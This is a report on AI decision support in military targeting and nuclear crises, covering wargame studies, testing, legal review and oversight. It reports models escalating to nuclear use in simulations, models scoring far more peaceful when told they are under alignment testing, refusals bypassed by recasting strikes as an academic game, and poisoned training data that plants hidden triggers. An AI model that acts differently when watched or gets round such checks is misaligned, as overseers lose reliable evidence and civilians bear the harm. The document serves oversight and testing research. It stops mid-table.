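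Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, so they could bluff. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

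Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's random accidents made an already extreme choice worse. No model selected any of the eight options for conceding something, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

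One of the models, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. But a safety test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look like a cautious adviser.

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use when they asked models separate questions instead of having them play a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team gave each version of each scenario to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

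Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from the number of turns. His games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance of nuclear use in each turn would give a 28% chance over a whole game. The rest probably comes from the game's design, which included an opponent who retaliated and a winner at the end.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice was inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, so it isn't necessarily bias.

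Safety tests may also make models look more peaceful than they would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's score dropped. Without the sentence, the chance of winning had the largest effect on the answer for 17 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to winning and to public support for the war. There was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian casualties.

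Other changes in wording also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested would make that decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is therefore weak protection, because planning staffs often describe their work as a wargame. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

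### What simulated play says about real advice

No commander took part in these simulations. The models mostly chose for a leader from a fixed list, and nobody with experience, legal training or a personal stake in the outcome reviewed the choice before it took effect. When Jensen and colleagues allowed "None of the above" as an answer in a small sample, the models chose it for 19% of the escalation questions. Across all topics, models that gave this answer usually proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, as real advisers also do.

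The simulations therefore can't show how likely an AI adviser is to cause a war, and they rarely show whether people would do better. Payne describes one exception, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The instability is more likely to carry over to real use. A staff officer who asks a model only once can't tell whether another run would recommend the opposite. The officer also chooses the prompt's wording, and a real crisis is full of deadlines and claims that the nation's survival is at stake. In Jensen and colleagues' test, sentences about survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points. A commander who receives only the officer's summary can't see how the prompt was worded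 or whether the recommendation would change on another run.

To learn how much advice from an AI model affects experienced officers' decisions, researchers would have to compare the decisions of officers who receive it with those of officers who don't. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of this kind.

### Designing decision support that people can check

Probasco and colleagues would first keep the system's scope narrow. They worry about products that companies present as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that can find enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to vehicles. A friendly chat window encourages users to try untested tasks. A model can fail even at a familiar task in a new place, for instance if it learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston and has to do so in Germany. A system's use can also change over time. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Maven began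 as a tool for analysing video and that its users later used it for targeting.

The display should also show uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways to present the same finding: a screen could show a 90% chance of an uprising, or it could show that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same three warning signs. The second version lets the commander ask how many past cases there were and whether this one resembles them. For a language model, the system could repeat the same question several times and show how often the model gives each answer. The cadets' greater trust in well-tested advisers suggests that trained users take reliability into account, but the experiment did not test whether a particular display improves decisions about targets.

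Showing sources would give reviewers the independent information they need. If a recommendation came with the original satellite image and its date, an officer could notice that the image was ten years old. The model's explanation is a poor substitute for sources. Language models can produce justifications that don't match how they reached an answer, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which explanations like these made people more likely to accept bad recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of civilian and other studies which found that the best defences against automation bias make people think critically and verify the output for themselves. One way to do this is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a view, as in the aircraft experiment.

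Probasco and colleagues also recommend that militaries train and formally qualify users, especially for lethal decisions, and keep checking whether whole units use the software well. Each unit would have an AI safety officer, similar to existing weapons safety officers, and would report errors so that others could learn from them. The paper bases these proposals on military practice and doesn't test them. The cadet study is the closest evidence for the training, but it compared two existing groups and did not assign anyone to a course.

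Researchers have tested some ways to change the model's advice directly. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, cut the average escalation score by as much as 48%. At the original temperature, telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Fifty words of general advice about escalation cut the score by only 8%.

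Both successful changes are free and require no technical training. But Elbaum and Panter ran each version only ten times and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate may recommend restraint when a firm response would have prevented an attack. A low temperature also makes the answers more consistent without making them more correct, and a commander could mistake that consistency for confidence.

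Limits on pace have the least direct evidence, even though the arithmetic depends heavily on them. Probasco and colleagues say that the speed and number of decisions should match the quality of the process and the risk, but don't give a figure. A military could find one by measuring how often its own reviewers catch errors. Airport security services similarly use software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener notices. In an exercise, a targeting staff could receive some recommendations with known errors, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and the share of these they reject would be an estimate of *c*.

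The exercise could then repeat the test at different speeds. Suppose the staff catch 80% of the planted errors when they review 100 recommendations a day and 30% when they review 1,000. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, the staff would miss 2 wrong targets a day at the slower pace and 70 at the faster one. A commander could use those numbers to set a daily limit on recommendations.

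## Testing and legal review before and after deployment

Suppose an army wants a program that finds artillery in drone video and recommends it as a target to a brigade's staff. An exercise with planted errors measures how well reviewers catch mistakes in the recommendations. The program also needs its own tests, and needs them again whenever the model, its data or its mission changes.

### From a stated purpose to approval

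Testing starts with a written statement of what the program is for and where it may run. The army might limit it to identifying artillery in open country, by day, in footage shot from below 3,000 metres. Without such limits, testers can't choose fair trials or tell users when the program is operating outside the conditions it can handle. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires a clear definition of the operating context. If the product comes from the civilian market, the team must also identify the "military delta", the ways in which war differs from the conditions the product was built for, and test how far performance drops. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, recommend writing test requirements into tenders and contracts, so that suppliers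 have to meet them to win the work.

Laboratory tests come next and mostly use recorded video. JSP 936 requires three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one for its developers to check their progress, and one for a different team to verify the result. Developers who could see the last set might unintentionally tune the model to it. The test videos should include cranes, irrigation pipes and logging trucks, because a high score on pictures of guns doesn't show how often the program mistakes other objects for guns.

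A friendly red team then attacks the system. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* explains that this term has two meanings. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful. The army needs both kinds. One group can try to make the program mistake a tractor for a gun, while another breaks into the network that carries the video and sees whether anyone raises the alarm.

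Realistic trials test the people and the software together. The brigade's own staff use the program in a field exercise with smoke, jamming, too little sleep and an opposing force that hides its guns. A program that did well in the laboratory may fail here because its warnings appear on a screen that the staff have no time to read.

Military lawyers review the system, and an official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the UK's JSP 936, the official's rank depends on a risk rating. Decisions on minor and moderate risks can stay within one part of the Ministry of Defence, while those on critical risks go to its second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating assumes that the safeguards are "in place and working as intended", so a team that overestimates how many errors its human reviewers catch could rate its project too low and avoid the senior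 officials who might have questioned the estimate. In the United States, some autonomous weapons also need senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### What clean trials can prove

Trials can rule out a high failure rate, but they can't show that a program never fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each use and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

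(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After n trials with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, 300 trials with no failures support a limit of about 1 in 100. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

The 95% confidence level means that a program with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about one time in 20. A supplier that tested 20 such programs could expect one to pass by luck, so the army needs to know about the failed attempts too. A bound of 1 in 1,000 may also not be good enough, because a staff that used a program with that failure rate 100 times a day would expect a failure every ten days.

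Independent trials are hard to get. Three thousand frames of the same ten parked guns, filmed on one sunny afternoon, are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. At 12 live trials a week, 3,000 would take almost five years, so most trials have to use recordings and simulations. But Assaad and Dorsey warn that simulations can't fully reproduce a battle and that no dataset is likely to capture everything about the place where a system will work. Testers can partly check the simulator by repeating a few hundred live trials in it and seeing whether the program fails in the same ones.

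### Why the bound weakens in war

The formula assumes that cases in battle come from the same distribution as cases in testing, and an enemy has every reason to change that distribution. A certain arrangement of netting and shadow might appear in only one of 10,000 random trials, but an enemy who learns that it hides a gun will use it on every gun.

Terrain can have the same effect without any enemy. Suppose the program passes 3,000 trials in open country and the brigade then moves towards a city. If 5% of its uses are now in built-up areas, and it fails 4% of the time there, those failures alone bring its overall failure rate to 1 in 500, twice the rate the trials seemed to rule out.

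Strictly speaking, a new version of the model starts with no clean trials. To complete 3,000 trials and still meet the Pentagon's goal of deploying frontier models within 30 days of release, testers would have to run 100 a day. They can do that with recorded questions and automatic scoring, but not with field exercises.

Language models are also difficult to test because some behave differently when they detect a test, as Chupilkin's experiment showed. More trials of the same kind don't help, since they only measure the test behaviour more precisely. Testers can reduce the problem by disguising tests as ordinary work, for instance by replaying real requests from a staff exercise, and by comparing the results with the model's behaviour in use.

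### Tampered training data and false inputs

An enemy can also interfere before testing by planting false examples in the training data, which may teach the model to ignore any vehicle with a particular marking. The program could then pass 3,000 trials if none of the test vehicles carried the marking. The 3/*n* bound does not account for a fault that appears only when someone triggers it.

Commercial models make this kind of attack harder to rule out, partly because the army may never have seen the original training data. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out that military systems built on these models are not properly separated from the civilian versions, so a weakness in the shared model, its data or the tools around it can affect both.

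False inputs are cheaper and can cause errors even in a sound model. Armies have used dummy tanks and guns for generations, and a decoy that fools an inattentive analyst may also fool software. Fake radio signals and planted reports that a building has changed hands are also false inputs. Checking a second kind of sensor helps, since a wooden gun that looks right on video probably won't give off the heat of one that has just fired.

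No single test can establish that nobody has tampered with a model, so the main defences are keeping records and separating test data from training data. JSP 936 requires teams to assure and record the provenance of data from collection until the AI uses it, and to analyse threats to the supply chain and the development environment. It also recommends collecting verification data separately from training data where possible, which would make a poisoned source less likely to corrupt both the test and the model.

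### The dispute over safety thresholds

Testers can't work out how many trials they need until someone decides what failure rate is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers have taken over this decision, and that the supposed race with China has become an excuse to exempt defence AI from thresholds that other dangerous technologies must meet.

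They use nuclear power as a comparison. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods of risk analysis during the Cold War arms race. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and the public's representatives should decide how much risk to accept. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

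According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies have borrowed these terms and weakened them. For example, they object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case is supposed to prove that a system meets an existing target. They also reject general benchmarks as evidence. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles doesn't show whether it can tell a gun from a crane.

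The cited "safety integrity levels" show how demanding established thresholds can be. For each level, the table adds the number of failure-free trials needed, by the 3/*n* rule, to reach its easiest end.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing when needed | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

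These levels would suit a function such as keeping a munition's warhead unarmed outside its permitted area. Engineers reach the higher levels by combining trials with design analysis and independent backups. Analysis is harder with machine learning because, as the UK Ministry of Defence notes, engineers often can't trace a requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it. One solution is to enforce critical limits with simple conventional code, which engineers can analyse, and use the learned model only for recognition.

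Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a test result means little without a threshold and a stated use. They have less evidence that the Pentagon has lowered its thresholds in practice, since they don't measure any fielded American system against an older standard. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied generative AI and led to a unit for rapid experiments. Few details are public about how that unit would test systems. The military's rules can also be vague. Directive 3000.09, for example, doesn't define "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks.

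A more difficult disagreement is over whether AI should be judged against human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. JSP 936 allows the comparison. When AI replaces an existing method, including human judgment, teams must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable, and may then aim to show that the new system is at least as good overall. A commander choosing between tired analysts and a program needs that comparison, but an average can hide errors that are repeated wherever the program is used. Fifty analysts who each miss 2% of hospitals will often miss different ones, and a colleague may notice, whereas a program that misses 1% may miss the same hospitals in every unit that uses it.

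### The cost of waiting

The AI Now Institute goes further and argues that the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military AI until there is sufficient assurance. The strongest objection is that delay also causes deaths. If software that warns convoys about roadside bombs would save two soldiers a month, an extra year of testing would result in 24 more deaths. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) argues that the Pentagon has to field AI faster than in the past to remain competitive, and that uncertainty about testing is one reason for slow adoption.

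That figure assumes the software works, which the tests are supposed to check. But limited fielding can supply some of the evidence. If 20 convoys each used the software five times a day, alongside their usual bomb-clearing methods, they would produce 3,000 uses in a month. The uses wouldn't all be independent, and a bomb that didn't go off might go unrecorded, so the bound would be looser than 1 in 1,000. The army would still learn how the software performs in real dust and on real roads, which it couldn't learn in a laboratory.

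The argument is weaker for the artillery program, because many of its errors would harm civilians who haven't agreed to take part in a trial. The brigade could instead run the program in the background. Analysts would choose targets without seeing its recommendations, and testers would later compare those recommendations with the analysts' choices. This would provide evidence from a real war without letting the program influence a strike. It would take longer than switching the program on, but far less time than waiting for perfect assurance.

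Limited fielding also needs an end point. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* combines speed with rigour through "assurance claims", each of which brings together the relevant evidence about a system, from the origin of its training data to its cybersecurity tests. The army can use a claim such as "misidentifies fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles in open country" to determine what the trial has to show before more units get the program, and what result should stop it.

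### What weapons reviews miss

When a party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires that state to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Assaad and Dorsey think the duty arguably binds every state as customary law, though scholars disagree.

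Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it outright, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse any weapon. Each state conducts its own reviews and rarely publishes them.

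These questions suit an artillery shell better than a program that recommends targets. Such a program injures nobody by itself, so a state might decide that it isn't a weapon or a means of warfare. If lawyers do review it, they could reasonably approve it, since a careful staff could use its recommendations lawfully. Assaad and Dorsey therefore believe systems such as Lavender could pass a review of their design. They see the greater difficulty in the speed and scale of the recommendations and in how a force uses them.

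Suppose lawyers approve the artillery program on the understanding that a brigade will review 40 recommendations a day and spend 15 minutes on each, or ten hours in all. Then war breaks out, and the program produces 1,800 a day. In the same ten hours, reviewers can spend only 20 seconds on each. The software hasn't changed, so lawyers who reviewed only its design would approve it again, even though the checking that made its use lawful has almost disappeared.

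A review of the method of warfare, which Article 36 also covers, could close much of this gap. The approval could state the types of target, the evidence a reviewer must see and the maximum number of recommendations per reviewer. A brigade that wanted to exceed the maximum would need a new review first. This would make the lawyers' assumptions binding, but only if somebody counts the recommendations and has the authority to stop them at the maximum.

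Assaad and Dorsey give further reasons to repeat reviews. A model can change after deployment, and users can find new purposes for it, as Maven's users did. The two writers call this "intention creep". It can also be unclear when to start reviewing civilian software, because a product bought for sorting photographs may never have seemed to need a weapons review. Lawyers can't examine every patch, so engineers would have to send them the changes that matter legally, such as a new kind of target or a higher rate of false identifications.

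### Monitoring and retesting

After approval, the army has to find out whether the AI system still works as well as it did in the trials. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest adapting tools that armed forces already use. Pilots keep logs of how their aircraft perform, and units hold after-action reviews to learn from each mission. An AI system can produce its own log, and the unit can include the system's mistakes in its reviews.

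Monitoring is useful only if people know in advance what result requires action. Suppose the trials suggested a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the army suspends the program after two confirmed failures in 500 uses. If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, there is about a 9% chance of suspending a sound program. If new terrain has raised the rate to 1 in 100, the chance of a suspension within 500 uses is about 96%. A stricter rule would miss fewer real increases in the failure rate but suspend more sound programs, and a looser rule would do the opposite.

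Only confirmed failures count under the rule. A wrong target may look like a success, as earlier cases showed, so analysts should also thoroughly investigate a random sample of recommendations each week, including ones that nobody has complained about. JSP 936 requires users to take a system out of service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it.

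Testers don't always have to start over when a model changes. They can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 recorded cases. The new version can fail only where the old one also fails or where the two disagree, so its failure rate can't exceed the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the old version's failure rate was bounded at 1 in 1,000 and the two never disagree on the 3,000 cases, the new version's bound is about 2 in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence. If they do disagree, testers can concentrate on those cases.

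This shortcut doesn't work for a new mission, because the recorded cases come from the old one. Moving the artillery program to a city or handing it to an ally requires new trials in that setting. Persi Paoli and Afina recommend revalidating and retraining systems before a state reuses or sells them, since behavior a model learned for its first deployment may be wrong for the next.

### US acquisition guidance and JSP 936

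Whether a project follows this sequence depends partly on what its staff must document at the start. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Pentagon's main process for buying software. It lists 20 policy documents that staff may need and traces two hypothetical projects through the planning stage: an AI system that recommends targets to a human user in the field, and a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

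For each of five concerns, they judged whether the guidance gave staff clear instructions, partial help or no help. They found the guidance generally adequate for the flight planner, but for the targeting system they rated only testing as explicitly covered. That rating relies on supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office. A team that doesn't find those documents may test the model as if it were ordinary software that always gives the same output for the same input.

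The other four concerns, including human oversight, got partial ratings. The Pentagon has published principles on accountability and human control, but the main instruction requires no oversight plan, and no review before development begins checks that people can override or disengage the system. Someone using the targeting system has a harder job than a mission planner checking a flight route against fuel, weight and weather, because the user has to notice when the system is working outside the conditions it was built for.

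The guidance on data and security also doesn't clearly require a record that connects each released version to its training data, model and settings. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell whether a failure of the targeting system came from poisoned data, a software exploit or an untrustworthy component from a supplier.

| Issue | US software guidance, according to Lugo and Davis | JSP 936 |
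|---|---|---|
| Training data | No minimum content on origin or quality of labels | Teams must record data's origin from collection to use |
| Testing | Clear, but partly in supplementary documents | Teams must demonstrate targets with confidence that matches the risk |
| Human oversight | Principles, but no required plan or review point | Teams must state where people are involved and who is accountable in each context of use |
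| Changes after fielding | No set triggers for retraining or renewed approval | Teams must reassess ethical risk after material changes |

Lugo and Davis studied documents rather than real projects. One analyst made all the ratings, and a capable project office could fill the gaps on its own. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate route for AI within the existing process, so that good practice doesn't depend on which office runs a project.

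JSP 936 puts more of the requirements in one place, but it is also unfinished. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development, and tells staff to "learn by doing". It deliberately provides no scale of dependability, so the officials who own each risk must judge whether the evidence is good enough. The heads of the ministry's main organisations must submit annual statements of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check. By 2025, each of these organisations had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The appointments don't show that any officer has stopped a project.

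### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Testing also needs people who don't depend on the project's success. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The armed services run most of the trials, while the office oversees the testing and reports on whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

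In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that the law didn't require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected this to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30. This is a much deeper cut than the halving of staff that Kane and Chaudhry describe, although the figures exclude military personnel. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, puts the total at 45 posts by January 2026, so the office has recovered some of them.

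The number of weapons programmes it oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had been cancelled or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six immediately after the staffing cut. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

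The office may be especially likely to miss AI projects that take one of the Pentagon's faster routes. In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress noted that only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one such route were on the oversight list in February. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid some tests. The letter also complains that the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July.

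Hegseth's case for speed has some merit, since a slow test office can keep a useful weapon from troops who need it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked the loss of independent oversight. GAO based its warning largely on interviews with the remaining staff, and its published findings don't name a weapon that reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. But the staff mainly feared "undocumented" shortcomings, and with fewer people to document them, a lack of reported faults is weaker evidence that the weapons work.

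## Oversight by commanders, legislatures and other states

Faults that testers miss are often discovered only after a strike, and sometimes only because outsiders investigate. On 29 August 2021 a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Analysts had watched a white Toyota for hours and believed its driver was preparing an attack. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". Twelve days after the strike, the *New York Times* showed that the driver worked for an American aid group, and a week later the Pentagon admitted the mistake. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no breach of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

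Nobody has shown that AI played a part in that strike. But the same people would have to uncover an AI system's error, and none of them has both all the evidence and the power to fix the system everywhere it is used.

### Commanders and military lawyers

A commander can get the strike video, the crew's messages and the software's log within hours, if the unit kept them. The commander can also act fastest, by suspending the software or ordering an investigation. Pentagon policy requires units to report up the chain of command any credible information about possible violations of the law of war. But the commander may have approved the strike, and a brigade commander who suspends a faulty program stops only that brigade from using it.

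Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to AI errors because software can't commit a crime. If a program labels a bakery as an arms store and an officer approves the strike in good faith, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. The commander is still responsible for decisions such as allowing only 20 seconds for each review, or continuing to use the program after reports that it mislabels buildings. To judge those decisions, investigators need to know which warnings reached the commander and when.

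Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the Iranian school. If the reporting is correct, someone had already noticed that the data was weak, and newer software might not have helped. The Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation when the article appeared in July.

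Military lawyers can see target files before a strike and tell the commander that an attack would be unlawful, but the commander decides. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with the independence of this advice. The law gives senior lawyers little job security, though, and Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Secrecy can also limit legal review, because a lawyer without clearance for an intelligence source can't check whether it supports the label that software gave a building.

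### Inspectors general, legislators and courts

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The office can demand the department's records and subpoena documents from contractors, including AI suppliers. It can recommend that the military withdraw a system but can't order the withdrawal. The secretary can block an inquiry that needs access to operational plans or sensitive intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and his counterparts at more than a dozen other agencies.

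The armed services committees in Congress can hold secret hearings, subpoena witnesses, withhold money and change the law. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to them each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The act for fiscal 2026 added a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

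A legislator who learns in a classified briefing about a fault in an AI system can't describe it in public or show the system's log to an outside engineer. The majority party also controls most subpoenas, so a committee may be slow to investigate a president from that party. German law reduces that problem by letting a quarter of the Bundestag defence committee's members force an inquiry.

Courts get evidence only when someone prosecutes or sues, and American judges rarely review the choice of a target. In 1998, US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration had linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, ruling that the decision to attack was a political question, which judges could not decide.

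Commercial lawsuits have revealed more about military AI. The litigation over Anthropic made the Pentagon's reasons for blacklisting the company public. Just Security reports that in June 2026, in a separate lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon's AI chief swore that Grok had contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war. It also reports that US forces used Maven to hit 2,000 targets in four days of that war. Neither case gave people living near those targets a way to challenge a strike.

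### Allies and the press

In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch had relied on intelligence from the US-led coalition. The Dutch public did not learn that the aircraft was Dutch until 2019, when journalists from NRC and NOS revealed it.

Allies can learn about a fault through shared headquarters or because they use the same software. In a coalition air campaign, a country can usually refuse a mission for its own aircraft and withhold intelligence or the use of its bases, but it can't make the United States release a log. This limit matters more now that NATO uses the Maven Smart System, because if American staff find a fault and mark the report for US eyes only, allied staff may keep using software with the same fault.

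Journalists and aid groups can sue for documents under freedom-of-information laws, but otherwise they have even less power to compel disclosure. They have access to survivors, satellite images and sometimes leaks, though an insider who gives them a classified log risks prison. They can often establish that the dead were civilians, but they can rarely find out whether software recommended the building as a target or what a reviewer saw on the screen.

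### The Senate committee's framework of June 2026

All of these overseers depend on records that the military may not keep. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed requiring such records in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

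Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains the main framework, which covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the framework largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also draws on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping people in authority over lethal force. The framework would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

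The loitering munition described earlier, which hunts for rocket launchers inside a box on the map, shows what the main requirements would involve.

| The system must, where practicable | For the munition | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Let people supervise it during the mission | The crew watches its video and status | This needs a working radio link |
| Let people intervene or end the use of force at every stage | The crew can send an abort command | The munition can't pull up in its last seconds |
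| Have fail-safes that allow manual control under jamming, false signals or attack | The crew can take over the steering | Jamming usually cuts off manual control first |
| Explain its status and decision logic | The display shows why it took a vehicle for a launcher | Image-recognition software may have no reason that a person can follow |
| Keep records of targeting data, decision logic and human actions | The system stores images, scores and commands | Anything stored only on the munition is lost when it explodes |

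The bill deals with these difficulties by adding exceptions. All five requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three apply only "when appropriate given system design". Some flexibility is unavoidable, because jamming can block radio signals whatever the law requires. But a designer could build a weapon that nobody can recall and then argue that recall would not suit its design. Whoever approves the weapon would have to ask whether a different design could have done the job.

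The requirement to keep records applies whatever the system's design, and it may be the most useful requirement for overseers. It is meant to let investigators review an attack afterwards. For a munition, that probably means transmitting the key images before impact. For a language model, investigators would need the exact version, settings and inputs to rerun the request.

The framework sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to life if they fail to work as designed, and sorts AI capabilities separately by the risk to data and missions. A targeting program could therefore reach the higher level for AI because its failure would disrupt a mission, but that level's definition doesn't mention civilians whom a wrong recommendation might kill. Crews would have to practise finding targets without the software, and could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. Before prototyping,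 one under secretary or another official the defense secretary chooses would review the design in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon at that stage.

The committee also wants the Pentagon to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful to record because they are more common than disasters and easier to admit. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976, and aviation regulators generally don't fine a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation. A soldier who almost approved a strike on a clinic might need similar protection to report it.

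Suppliers would have to report as well. Section 1634 applies to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or that use a model from a developer that did. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about an acute national security risk, which could include a model that deceives its users or evades its safeguards. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. But the 72 hours would start only when the company becomes aware of the problem, and a supplier that can't see how its model is used on a classified network may never become aware of it.

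### Rival bills on surveillance and nuclear weapons

The committee chose among several competing bills. They differ most in their bans and in the exceptions to them.

| Proposal | Domestic surveillance | Nuclear weapons | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
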